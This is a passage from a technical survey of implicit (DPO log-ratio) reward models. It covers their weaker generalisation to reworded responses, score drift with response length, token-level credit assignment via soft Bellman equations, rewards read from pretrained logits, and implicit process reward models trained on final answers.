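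In experiments with more realistic data, Razin and colleagues trained six language models of 1B to 8B parameters on either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They also had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses and translate them into French and Spanish. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases had kept the original meaning. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six models and three training runs for each.

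| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
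| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, held out | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The models trained on RewardMATH provide the clearest evidence for the theory. The explicit and implicit models were both about 97% accurate on held-out pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which cover the same subject in different wording, the explicit models reached 98.8% while the implicit ones fell almost to chance.

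The UltraFeedback results are harder to interpret. Explicit models were more accurate on the paraphrases, but paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by almost the same amount, 6.5 points for explicit models and 6.7 for implicit ones, so most of the gap was already present on the ordinary held-out pairs. Razin and colleagues explain this by saying that held-out responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words, so they also test sensitivity to wording. This is plausible, but it makes the paraphrase test less informative than it first appears. Translation into French lowered the accuracy of explicit models by 10.7 points and that of implicit ones by only 3.0.

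Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found a gap of less than three points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. One likely reason is that they trained on about 100,000 pairs instead of 2,000. With more training data, fewer of the words and phrases in a test response are new, so an implicit reward should lose less accuracy. The two experiments also differed in language model, training length and β, so the amount of data may not fully explain the different results.

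When the subject changed as well as the wording, implicit reward models often did better than explicit ones. After training on UltraFeedback, they were 22 points more accurate on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and 8 points more accurate on its code pairs. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage, and it may not be reliable. Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma-2B on RewardBench's reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code. The explicit model led by 83.0% to 71.7% after training on UltraFeedback, but the implicit model led by 73.6% to 62.0% after training on Arena.

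Razin and colleagues ruled out two other possible causes of the gap with tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was that an implicit reward uses the hidden representation of every token, while an explicit one normally uses only the last token's. But an explicit model that averages all the tokens' representations gave similar results to the standard one. The other was the reference model, but leaving it out made little difference to the pattern for implicit rewards.

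A third kind of reward model, the generative reward model, reads a response and a question about whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability of the token "Yes". After training on RewardMATH, these models were 91.8% accurate on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, compared with 51.5% for implicit ones. Token probabilities can therefore give a score that is robust to wording, provided that the score uses the probability of the same token every time instead of the probabilities of the words in the response.

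All these experiments scored complete responses, and Razin and colleagues leave the scoring of intermediate steps to future work. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work for the broader claim that token-level process rewards fit their training data well but often generalise poorly. It adds that assigning credit to many tokens from a single outcome produces a noisy signal.

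### Generating answers and judging them

Another explanation for the accuracy gap is that an implicit reward model is also a generator. Its score for a correct answer can rise only if the answer becomes more probable, so learning to judge answers might require learning to produce them. Solving a problem is often harder than checking a solution, and an explicit reward model only has to check.

Razin and colleagues prove that a policy's implicit rewards can rank responses accurately without the policy becoming much more likely to generate correct ones. If every correct response to a prompt has a reward of δ and every incorrect one a reward of 0, the implicit rewards of the optimal policy also differ by δ, so they rank every correct response above every incorrect one. Yet the total probability of correct responses is at most exp(δ/β) times what it was under the reference model.

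With β and δ both at 0.01, this factor is about 2.7. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a million attempts, the new model does so fewer than three times in a million, even though its implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. Larger margins allow a much larger increase, but any positive margin is enough for correct ranking.

The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training will produce it. Razin and colleagues therefore trained reward models on Hamiltonian cycles, which are easy to check but hard to find. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits every point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by looking up each link, but no known method of finding one stays fast as networks grow. The training data had 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid route as the preferred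 response and an invalid one as the rejected response.

Implicit reward models built on Pythia-1B ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly on 200 new networks, compared with 98.0% for explicit ones. Razin and colleagues also had the implicit models generate one route for each training and test network, and none of the routes was valid.

This is strong evidence against the claim that an implicit reward model must be able to generate good answers before it can recognise them. But the task may suit implicit rewards unusually well. The valid and invalid routes contain the same ten numbers, so the test responses have no unfamiliar tokens. A route is also invalid if any two neighbouring points are not linked, which a score summed over tokens can easily detect. In an essay or a long proof, finding an error may require comparing different parts of the text.

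Swamy and colleagues (2025) give the difficulty of generation a larger role. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, they argue that DPO usually produces worse policies than training an explicit reward model and then applying reinforcement learning, because in many tasks judging responses is easier than generating them. Razin and colleagues note that this claim concerns the quality of the final policy, and that it could be true even if the difficulty of generation doesn't explain why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately.

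*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, applies the argument to the reward model itself. It attributes the weaker generalisation of implicit rewards to the difficulty of generation and reports that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit it well. It also reports that large vocabularies make learning inefficient because most of their tokens are rare. Model size does not seem to have limited the fit in Razin and colleagues' comparison on UltraFeedback and RewardMATH, since both kinds of reward model ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. But those training sets were small, and a larger one could be harder to fit.

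The paper's proposed remedy is to remove the softmax, the step that turns the network's raw token scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the example with "yes" and "no", the raw scores of "certainly" and "nope" would then stay the same, so "certainly" would no longer lose reward. But it would still tie with "nope", because the update contains no information about either word. Removing the softmax may therefore improve the reward without making it respond to meaning. The resulting score is also no longer a ratio of probabilities.

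### Why the score can drift with length

The implicit reward of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a small tendency at each token can add up to a large total in a long response. In theory, length should not matter, because an exactly optimal policy gives two equally good answers to a prompt the same implicit reward. If true rewards are either 0 or 1, that policy's implicit rewards for any two answers to the same prompt differ by at most 1.

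A trained policy is only approximately optimal, and training also changes its style. When the trained policy writes the text, the average token reward at each position is β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is never negative. The average is never positive when the reference model writes it. A response's score is the sum of its token rewards, so small differences between the models tend to raise the scores of longer responses from the trained policy and lower the scores of longer responses from the reference model.

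Suppose there are two equally good ways to continue a sentence, and training has moved their probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4. The average log-ratio at this position is 0.020 if the trained policy chooses the continuation and −0.020 if the reference model does. With β at 0.05, a solution by the trained policy with 1,000 such positions would have an average score of about 1, and one with 4,000 would average about 4. This 3-point difference is due entirely to length and is larger than the theoretical maximum difference between a right and a wrong answer.

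Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, found this kind of drift in mathematical reasoning. They took 32 solutions by Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B to one problem from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and added up the log-ratios between this model and the Qwen2.5-7B base model. In all 32 solutions, the running total rose with the number of tokens, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher totals. Incorrect solutions are usually longer than correct ones, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward is an unreliable way to choose between solutions.

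The formula predicts the upward drift for text written by the trained model. But one problem cannot show how often the drift is large enough to reverse a ranking. Yang and colleagues present the result as a set of curves and do not report how well the totals separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

Dividing the implicit reward by the number of tokens removes a drift that is proportional to length, but the link to the true reward holds only for the total, not the average. If two responses each have a total of 0.4, a 100-token response scores 0.004 and a 400-token response scores 0.001. If both totals are −0.4, the longer response scores higher. Averaging also makes isolated errors harder to detect. With β at 0.05, a token with a log-ratio of −10 lowers the total by 0.5, but it lowers the average by 0.005 in a 100-token response and by only 0.0005 in a 1,000-token one.

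Dividing a response's score by its length is easier to justify when training does the same, as in SimPO and N-DPO, because the training comparisons then determine the average directly. If the model learned from totals, dividing by length afterwards produces a score that training did not fit.

Yang and colleagues avoid the sum altogether. Their method takes the log-ratio of a single token, z, immediately after the end of the solution:

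β × ln(π(z | x, y) / π_ref(z | x, y))

The model never uses the token z in ordinary text. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, an additional loss trains this score to be 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones. The reference probability of z is tiny and almost constant, at about e⁻²³ in one example, so a fixed number can replace it and the reference model doesn't have to read the solution. With β at 0.1, a score of 1 requires a probability of only e⁻¹³, or about two in a million, so the extra training hardly affects the text the model writes.

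The resulting score is similar to an explicit reward model's. It depends on the hidden representation at the end of the response and on one row of the unembedding matrix, not on the probabilities of the words in the solution. Yang and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B with five mathematics benchmarks. They measured F1, which combines the share of positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds. The model's average F1 for judging its own solutions was 79.6, compared with 49.2 after reinforcement learning without the additional loss.

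## How the reward is divided among tokens

The implicit reward of a response is the sum of its token rewards, but the individual terms don't necessarily show which words made the response good or bad. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) proves that each token reward is an advantage when the policy is ideally trained. Real preference data constrain only the sums, so how a trained network splits a sum among tokens depends on how it generalises.

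### From soft values to token rewards

The proof applies the formula for the best policy to one token at a time. Each token a, chosen in state s, earns a reward r(s, a), which may be zero everywhere except at the end of the response. The token also determines the text from which the policy continues, so its action value includes the value of the next state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(next state)

Here V is the soft value, which accounts for future rewards and for the KL penalty the policy pays to earn them:

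V(s) = β × ln( sum over all tokens a of π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/β) )

Together, these two lines are the soft Bellman equation. V is zero once the response has ended, so we can calculate it backwards from the end. With a very large β, V is close to the average outcome under the reference model, and with a very small β it is close to the best possible outcome.

In each state, the best policy has the same form as the best policy over whole responses, with Q in place of the reward and V in place of β × ln Z:

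π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

Taking logarithms gives the token reward:

β × ln(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(next state) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the action value minus the value of the position, so it is an advantage computed with soft values instead of ordinary ones. A token that receives no reward itself still has a positive token reward if it leads to a sufficiently better position. When we add up the token rewards in a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the soft value of the prompt. That soft value equals β × ln Z(x), so the sum matches the result for whole responses.

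### A tree with two choices

Suppose a model writes A or B, and then C or D. The reference model gives every token a probability of 0.5, β is 1, and the reward is 1 for the response "A C" and 0 for any other. After B, the reward is always 0, so the soft value is 0. After A, the soft value is ln(0.5 × e + 0.5) = 0.620, and at the start it is ln(0.5 × exp(0.620) + 0.5) = 0.357.

| Token | Reward if C earns it | Reward if A earns it and D loses it | Token reward | Probability under the best policy |
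|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.263 | 0.650 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.357 | 0.350 |
| C after A | 1 | 0 | 0.380 | 0.731 |
| D after A | 0 | −1 | −0.620 | 0.269 |
| C or D after B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 each |

In the first version, the whole reward comes at the last token. The token reward of A is 0 + 0.620 − 0.357 = 0.263, although A itself receives no reward. D also receives no reward, but its token reward is −0.620 because choosing D loses the value of the position after A.

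The second version has a reward of 1 at A and a penalty of 1 at D. The soft value after A is now −0.380, because the policy has already received the reward and can only lose it. The value at the start is still 0.357. A's token reward is 1 − 0.380 − 0.357 = 0.263, and those of C and D are again 0.380 and −0.620. We therefore cannot tell from the token rewards, even if they are perfect, whether the original reward was for writing A or for following it with C.

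The token rewards also differ from ordinary advantages, which leave out the KL penalty. Under the best policy in the table, the ordinary advantages are +0.256 for A and −0.475 for B. After A, they are +0.269 for C and −0.731 for D. These advantages have the same signs as the token rewards but different sizes.

With β at 0.1, A and C each have a token reward of 0.069, B has −0.861, and D after A has −0.931. The ceiling on implicit rewards also applies to single tokens, so at this β, good choices that the reference model already makes half the time score close to zero, while mistakes score close to −1.

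### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

The two versions of the reward in the tree are an example of potential-based shaping, which changes a reward function to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(next state) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state that is zero at the end of a response. In the tree, it is 1 after A and 0 everywhere else. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues add that it also preserves preferences between complete responses to the same prompt. Summing the token rewards in each response cancels all the potentials except the one at the prompt, which both responses share.

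They also prove that every token-level reward function has a log-ratio equivalent to it in this sense, which is why they describe DPO as able to learn any token-level reward. A developer can recover the right policy and preferences this way, but not the original reward of each token.

The log-ratio is the only one of the equivalent reward functions whose soft value is zero in every state. After A, for example, ln(0.5 × exp(0.380) + 0.5 × exp(−0.620)) is 0. Choosing the log-ratio is a convention, as *Se-DPO* acknowledges. *Se-DPO* defends the choice on practical grounds, since anyone with the same trained model and reference model will compute the same numbers.

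Skalse and colleagues study the general problem, which they call partial identifiability. A source of data usually determines a reward function only up to a set of transformations, and whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. It is harmless if someone only wants the best policy for the same task, but it matters if they want to know which words the labellers were rewarding.

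### Preferences between decisions

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, arrived at advantages differently, by considering how people form preferences. They argue that people choosing between two segments of behaviour are more likely to compare regret, which is how far each segment fell short of the best possible decisions. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the segment that collected more reward.

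In their example, every step has a reward of −1 and both segments last two steps, so each segment's total is −2. One segment follows the best route and has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4. Under the usual assumption, people would be indifferent between the two, but most people would presumably prefer the segment on the best route.

If people do judge by regret, standard training on their comparisons learns the optimal advantage, which developers then mistakenly use as a reward. Knox and colleagues prove that this is harmless when the advantage is exact. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so a policy that maximises the total still chooses the best action in each state. Reinforcement learning is also unnecessary in this case, because picking the highest-scoring action in each state is already optimal.

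A learned advantage contains errors, though. If the best action in some state scores above zero, a policy may be able to collect reward indefinitely by looping through that state. A language model cannot return to an earlier state, because every token makes the text longer, but such errors could still contribute to the drift with length described earlier.

The two accounts of human preferences make the same predictions for complete responses to the same prompt, but different predictions for unfinished ones. If only C earns the reward in the tree, the unfinished responses "A" and "B" have both earned nothing, so the usual assumption predicts a tie, while the regret account predicts a preference for A. Ordinary DPO data compare finished responses, so they cannot show which account is right.

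### What the training data leave open

If training reached the best policy for every possible response, the response probabilities would determine each token's probability, and only one set of log-ratios would be possible. But real datasets contain a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Suppose labellers compare only "A C" with "B D", and their choices imply a reward gap of 1. The table shows the token rewards of three policies that fit this comparison equally well.

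| Token | Best policy | Policy that changes only the first choice | Policy that changes only the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.263 | 0.380 | 0 |
| B | −0.357 | −0.620 | 0 |
| C after A | 0.380 | 0 | 0.380 |
| D after A | −0.620 | 0 | −0.620 |
| C after B | 0 | 0 | 0.380 |
| D after B | 0 | 0 | −0.620 |
| Gap between "A C" and "B D" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Within "A C", one policy gives all the credit to A and another gives it all to C. All three policies have the same loss, so which one training produces depends on the network's starting point and what it has learned from other prompts. Comparing "A C" with "A D" would rule out the policy that changes only the first choice, because both responses begin with A. Pairs in a typical preference dataset seldom isolate a single decision in this way, because they diverge within a few words and never reach the same state again.

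The DPO loss adds up the token rewards with equal weights, so it doesn't single out the decisive token in a pair. Differences between tokens have to come from patterns across many pairs. Training pushes a word's probability both up and down when the word is equally common in preferred and rejected responses, and lowers it when the word appears mostly in rejected ones.

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the number of possible states is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length, so nearly every state a reward model scores is new to it and it must generalise. Even a small change of wording creates an unfamiliar state. They suggest that this helps explain why rephrasing a response can change its reward so much.

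### What the token rewards of trained models look like

Rafailov and colleagues examined token rewards in summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia 2.8B. In their main example, a post about negotiating a job offer, they inserted two errors into a correct summary, a salary of "250K" and a "management position". The token rewards identified both errors, even though the second came after the first, and changed little elsewhere.

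This is what successful credit assignment would look like, but the evidence is a coloured picture of a hand-edited summary, not a measurement. Inserted errors are also easier to detect than a model's own errors, because they may not fit the surrounding text. Rafailov and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative and call for a larger study.

*T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows three failures of DPO's token rewards with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the first, the prompt asked the model to capitalize only the first letter of "Test", but the model capitalized the whole word and still received a positive reward. In the second, the right answer was "one dog", but a wrong answer received a positive reward. In the third, the model gave the correct answer, 4, but did not receive a positive reward.

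The missing reward for "4" may not be an error. If the reference model already gave this token a probability of 0.99, its log-ratio could be at most about 0.01 under any policy. Positive rewards for wrong answers are harder to explain this way. But Zhou and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate an improvement over DPO, and three examples cannot show how common such failures are. They note that they could not measure the accuracy of token rewards because no benchmark existed.

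Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, give an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DPO's token rewards were large at line breaks in both the preferred and the rejected solution, and small at important amounts such as "$7" and "$133". They attribute this to the score's dependence on the probability of generating a token, which can be high even when the token is wrong.

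The objection needs some qualification because the ratio measures changes in fluency, so a fluent token that is equally probable under both models has a token reward of zero. Training that makes short paragraphs more common will raise the scores of line breaks whether or not they help solve the problem. The reference model's uncertainty may also raise these scores, since a line break is often one of several reasonable continuations and its probability has room to rise. A number copied from the previous line may already be almost certain.

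*Se-DPO* supports this explanation. It measured how much each token's reward varied over the second half of training and compared this with the reference model's entropy at that position, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over possible tokens. The rank correlation was 0.86, so token rewards tended to be less stable where the reference model was more uncertain. The relationship was weaker for tokens with large rewards.

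*Se-DPO* also ranked tokens by the absolute value of their rewards at successive stages of a DPO run. The rankings correlated more strongly with the final checkpoint's ranking as training progressed, but the top 20% of tokens early in training overlapped only partly with the top 20% at the end. *Se-DPO* infers from this that the high scores for punctuation and line breaks in earlier work reflect an early stage of training rather than a lasting fault of the implicit reward.

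The correlation does not establish that the rankings settle on the important tokens. It has to reach 1 at the final checkpoint whatever the final ranking is, so the rankings could settle on line breaks as easily as on the decisive numbers. The limited overlap does show that using the largest token rewards to find important words would produce a substantially different list at an earlier checkpoint.

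### Using token rewards for further training

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) first trains a model with DPO and then uses that model's token rewards in PPO, so the new policy receives a score at every token instead of only at the end. In theory, the PPO step should change nothing if the reference model and β stay the same, because the DPO model is already the best policy for its own implicit reward. With a weaker KL penalty, the best policy would move further from the reference model in the same direction as DPO. In practice, RTO can also help because PPO trains on new rollouts rather than DPO's fixed pairs.

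SePO uses a DPO model's token rewards to select tokens, then trains only on the highest-scoring tokens of preferred responses and the lowest-scoring tokens of rejected ones. T-REG instead gets its token scores by prompting the language model to rewrite an answer, once to make it better and once to make it worse, and comparing each token's probability under the two instructions. An extra term in the DPO loss then pushes the learned token rewards towards these scores.

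Zhou and colleagues ran all three methods on the same two base models. The table shows percentage win rates against GPT-4 models, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0 | 35.9 | 68.9 | 58.6 |
| RTO | 49.2 | 37.6 | 67.6 | 63.1 |
| SePO | 48.5 | 33.1 | Failed | Failed |
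| DPO with T-REG | 50.8 | 40.3 | 70.3 | 60.2 |

RTO improved on DPO in three of the four comparisons, by up to 4.5 points. SePO had mixed results on Llama, and on Gemma it produced a model that could not write reasonable answers, despite extensive tuning. When Zhou and colleagues used a DPO model's token rewards in T-REG instead of the prompted scores, Llama reached 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.9% on Arena-Hard. Both figures are higher than plain DPO's, so the token rewards seem to contain some useful information, but the prompted scores worked clearly better on Arena-Hard.

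*Se-DPO* sets each token's weight in the DPO loss using the size of the token's reward and the reference model's entropy. On Llama-3-8B with one set of preference labels, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 40.8% to 50.6%, while a version with fixed weights reached only 41.2%. However, the average score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Token rewards can therefore improve results on one benchmark without accurately measuring which tokens mattered.

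Chen and colleagues address the problem of fluency by separating token scoring from text generation. Their reward model, Q-RM, scores a candidate token given the text so far, and its scores are never used as probabilities for generating text. They argue that the difference between two tokens' scores in the same state matches the difference between their optimal action values. The derivation assumes that the optimal policy is almost deterministic, and it replaces a quantity that varies between pairs with a constant.

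In mathematical reasoning, policies trained with Q-RM solved more problems on the first attempt than policies trained with an outcome reward model. The average gain was 5.85 points with PPO and 4.70 points with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, even though the outcome model could be more accurate at ranking complete responses. Accuracy at ranking complete responses is therefore a poor guide to how useful a reward will be for individual tokens.

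Q-RM trains on the average score of each complete response, and many different splits among the tokens give the same average, so the data still leave the split ambiguous. Separating the reward from text generation changes which split the network learns, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the new split is better for mathematics.

### Rewards read from a pretrained model's logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make the much stronger claim that every language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward model. They call its output the endogenous reward and prove that it is equivalent to the reward inferred by offline inverse reinforcement learning. This technique infers the reward that seems to explain recorded behaviour, which in this case is the training text.

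The method uses the network's logits, the raw token scores that the softmax converts into probabilities. The soft Bellman equation allows us to treat the logits of any language model as action values for some reward. If β is 1 and we leave out the reference model, the soft value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary. The reward of a token is then its logit minus the soft value of the next state, which we can rewrite as

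ln π(a | s) + V(s) − V(next state)

A token's endogenous reward is its log-probability plus a shaping term, which is the soft value before the token minus the soft value after it. When the rewards are summed over a whole response, the soft values cancel except at the two ends. The value at the start depends only on the prompt, so if the value at the end is zero, the endogenous reward ranks responses to the same prompt exactly as their log-probabilities do.

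Log-probabilities contain some information about quality, as the MATH experiment described earlier showed. But inverse reinforcement learning treats whatever the demonstrators did as a good attempt at their goal. Training text includes mistakes, advertising and deliberate nonsense, so a token that imitates them well gets a high score.

Maximising such a reward also favours dull text. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this problem triviality bias and studies it using the log-probabilities of a model fine-tuned on high-quality examples. If the objective contains only these log-probabilities, the most probable token earns the highest immediate reward at each step, however little it adds. The proposed correction compares the fine-tuned model with a generalist model and adjusts for the token's probability, so the reward again depends on how two models differ.

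Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, also accept that the endogenous reward measures how likely the text is, not whether its reasoning is sound. Yet they claim in their appendix that the reward recovered from the logits is unique. They argue that the softmax requires the probabilities in each state to sum to 1, which fixes the potential and so removes the ambiguity caused by shaping.

The argument fails because adding a constant to every logit in a state leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, and so do logits of 12 and 11, but the soft value rises from 2.313 to 12.313. Adding 10 to the logits lowers the reward of the token that leads into the state by 10 and raises the reward of the next token by the same amount.

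This ambiguity can occur in a real network. Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding matrix shifts all the logits in a state by an equal amount, which varies from state to state. Because the softmax is unaffected by this shift, the altered network would produce text with the same probabilities and have the same training loss, but its endogenous token rewards would be different. Rafailov and colleagues identify this per-state constant with the potential in reward shaping.

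*LC-ERD* describes its unique reward as the one with the smallest norm, or overall size. Such a rule can select one of the equivalent rewards, but it is an additional convention, and next-token training does not make a network's logits follow it. The DPO log-ratio avoids the free constant because it uses only normalised probabilities, but it still relies on the convention that every soft value is zero.

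The method in *LC-ERD* doesn't depend on the uniqueness claim. Its final reward adds another shaping term that contains the same soft values with the opposite sign, so they cancel, leaving the base model's log-probability plus the change in a KL divergence between the policy and a consensus distribution. Chen and colleagues build this distribution from sampled solutions whose final answers pass a check.

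With Qwen2.5-72B, the method solved 65.2% of the MATH problems, compared with 53.9% for an endogenous-reward baseline and 46.2% for the base model. The baseline's gain suggests that a pretrained model's likelihoods are somewhat useful as a reward. The method's further gain is not evidence that the logits contain a reward for correct reasoning, because its answer check adds information about correctness from outside the model.

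## Step-by-step rewards learned from final answers alone

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution and normally learns from labels on those steps. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues proposed training one without step labels. They train a model's implicit reward on whether whole solutions reach the right final answer, then score each step by adding up its token rewards. These scores work well for choosing among finished solutions and have helped in some reinforcement learning experiments, but they are less reliable for locating errors.

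### Why step labels are expensive

Labeling steps by hand requires an expert to read every line of every solution. The labels are also hard to define. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that reasoning doesn't divide naturally into steps, and an incorrect step can still help by ruling out an approach.

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, labels the steps of a solution automatically. A language model writes several continuations from the end of each step. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, while a hard label is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 continuations.

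The resulting labels are noisy. If continuations from a step succeed 10% of the time, a set of eight includes at least one success 57% of the time, so the step's hard label is close to a coin toss. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the usual training losses depend critically on precise step labels, which remain difficult to obtain. Reinforcement learning requires even more labeling because the policy keeps changing, and a PRM then needs labels for the new rollouts.

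*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses "implicit PRM" for any method that infers step scores without step labels, including those in which a model evaluates its own reasoning. Here, the term refers only to PRMs whose scores are log-ratios.

### Training on right and wrong answers

Yuan and colleagues give each solution the usual implicit reward, r(y) = β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)), with the prompt left out for brevity. The model can learn from pairs, using DPO with the correct solution as the preferred response. It can also learn from single solutions, using the cross-entropy loss

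−l × ln σ(r(y)) − (1 − l) × ln(1 − σ(r(y)))

where l is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. This loss treats σ(r(y)) as the probability that the solution is correct. Training raises the probabilities of correct solutions and lowers those of incorrect ones.

Training with cross-entropy can use problems that the model always or never solves, because it doesn't need both a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. Unlike DPO, it also makes the absolute level of the reward matter. But the ceiling on the rewards of good responses limits how well a log-ratio can fit these labels. If β is 0.05 and the reference model solves a problem half the time, the average reward of its correct solutions cannot exceed 0.035, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.509. Unless the network memorises its training solutions, most of the reduction in loss has to come from lowering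 the rewards of incorrect ones.

The score of an unfinished solution, or prefix, is the sum of its token rewards so far:

q(prefix) = β × ln(π(prefix) / π_ref(prefix))

The reward for a step is the change in q from the beginning of the step to its end.

### What a prefix score averages

Yuan and colleagues justify scoring prefixes this way with their Proposition 3.1:

q(prefix) = β × ln(average of exp(r(y)/β) over the complete responses y that the reference model would write from the prefix)

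To prove it, we split a response into the prefix and the rest, whose probabilities multiply:

exp(r(y)/β) = [π(prefix) / π_ref(prefix)] × [π(rest | prefix) / π_ref(rest | prefix)]

The first ratio is the same for every continuation. The average of the second ratio, over continuations drawn from the reference model, is

Σ π_ref(rest | prefix) × [π(rest | prefix) / π_ref(rest | prefix)] = Σ π(rest | prefix) = 1

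The average of exp(r(y)/β) is therefore π(prefix) / π_ref(prefix), and β times its logarithm is q(prefix).

Yuan and colleagues describe q as an exact expectation of the outcome reward, and therefore as an action value. The outcome reward in their proposition is r(y), the model's own score for the finished response, which may not match whether the answer is correct. The proof holds for any two language models, provided the reference model gives no possible continuation a probability of zero, and it doesn't depend on labels, a loss function or any training. For the model fine-tuned on sea shanties, q is an exponential average of how much the finished text would resemble a shanty.

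In the tree example from the previous section, Proposition 3.1 holds for all three policies that fitted the comparison between "A C" and "B D", even though they gave A different token rewards. Under the best policy, for example, "A C" scores 0.643 and "A D" scores −0.357, so the token reward of A is ln(0.5 × exp(0.643) + 0.5 × exp(−0.357)) = 0.263. A prefix score is always consistent with the same model's final scores, but it is accurate only if those final scores are accurate for the continuations the reference model might write, and training covers very few of these continuations.

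Even with perfect final scores, q would differ from the action value of the policy being trained. It averages over continuations from the reference model, which may succeed less often from a given prefix than the current policy does. The average is also exponential, so it gives more weight to successes than to failures.

### The effect of β

Suppose that the final score is exactly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, setting aside the constant for each prompt. If the reference model succeeds from a prefix with probability p, the soft value of the prefix is

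β × ln(p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

| Chance of success (p) | Soft value with β = 1 | Soft value with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.935 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.620 | 0.965 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.885 |
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.770 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.05. At this setting, a prefix from which the reference model succeeds only 1% of the time still has a soft value of 0.770. In the equation example, writing "14" instead of "8" reduces the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1. If these are the reference model's chances, the soft value falls only from 0.995 to 0.885.

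When β is this small, the soft value is close to 1 + β × ln p unless p is extremely low. The reward for a step is then about β times the logarithm of the chance of success after the step divided by the chance before it. A step that raises the chance from 1% to 2% gets a reward of 0.035, the same as one that raises it from 50% to 100%. A step that lowers the chance from 1% to zero gets −0.770, about four times the penalty for a fall from 50% to 1%. A small β therefore makes the score depend mainly on whether the reference model can still reach a correct answer, and much less on how often it does.

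Proposition 3.2 shows that q lies between the average of the final scores and their maximum, approaching the average when β is very large and the maximum when β is very small. Yuan and colleagues argue that q could therefore be more accurate than Math-Shepherd's labels. In their view, hard labels are too high, and soft labels are too low on difficult problems because a weak model rarely finds a correct continuation.

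But an intermediate estimate isn't necessarily better. The plain average is exactly right for estimating the reference model's own chance of success, and 0.965 is a poor estimate of 0.5. The best β for estimating how often a stronger model would succeed depends on how much stronger that model is. Experiments are better evidence, and Yuan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which an exponential average selected solutions better than either kind of label did.

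### Choosing among finished solutions

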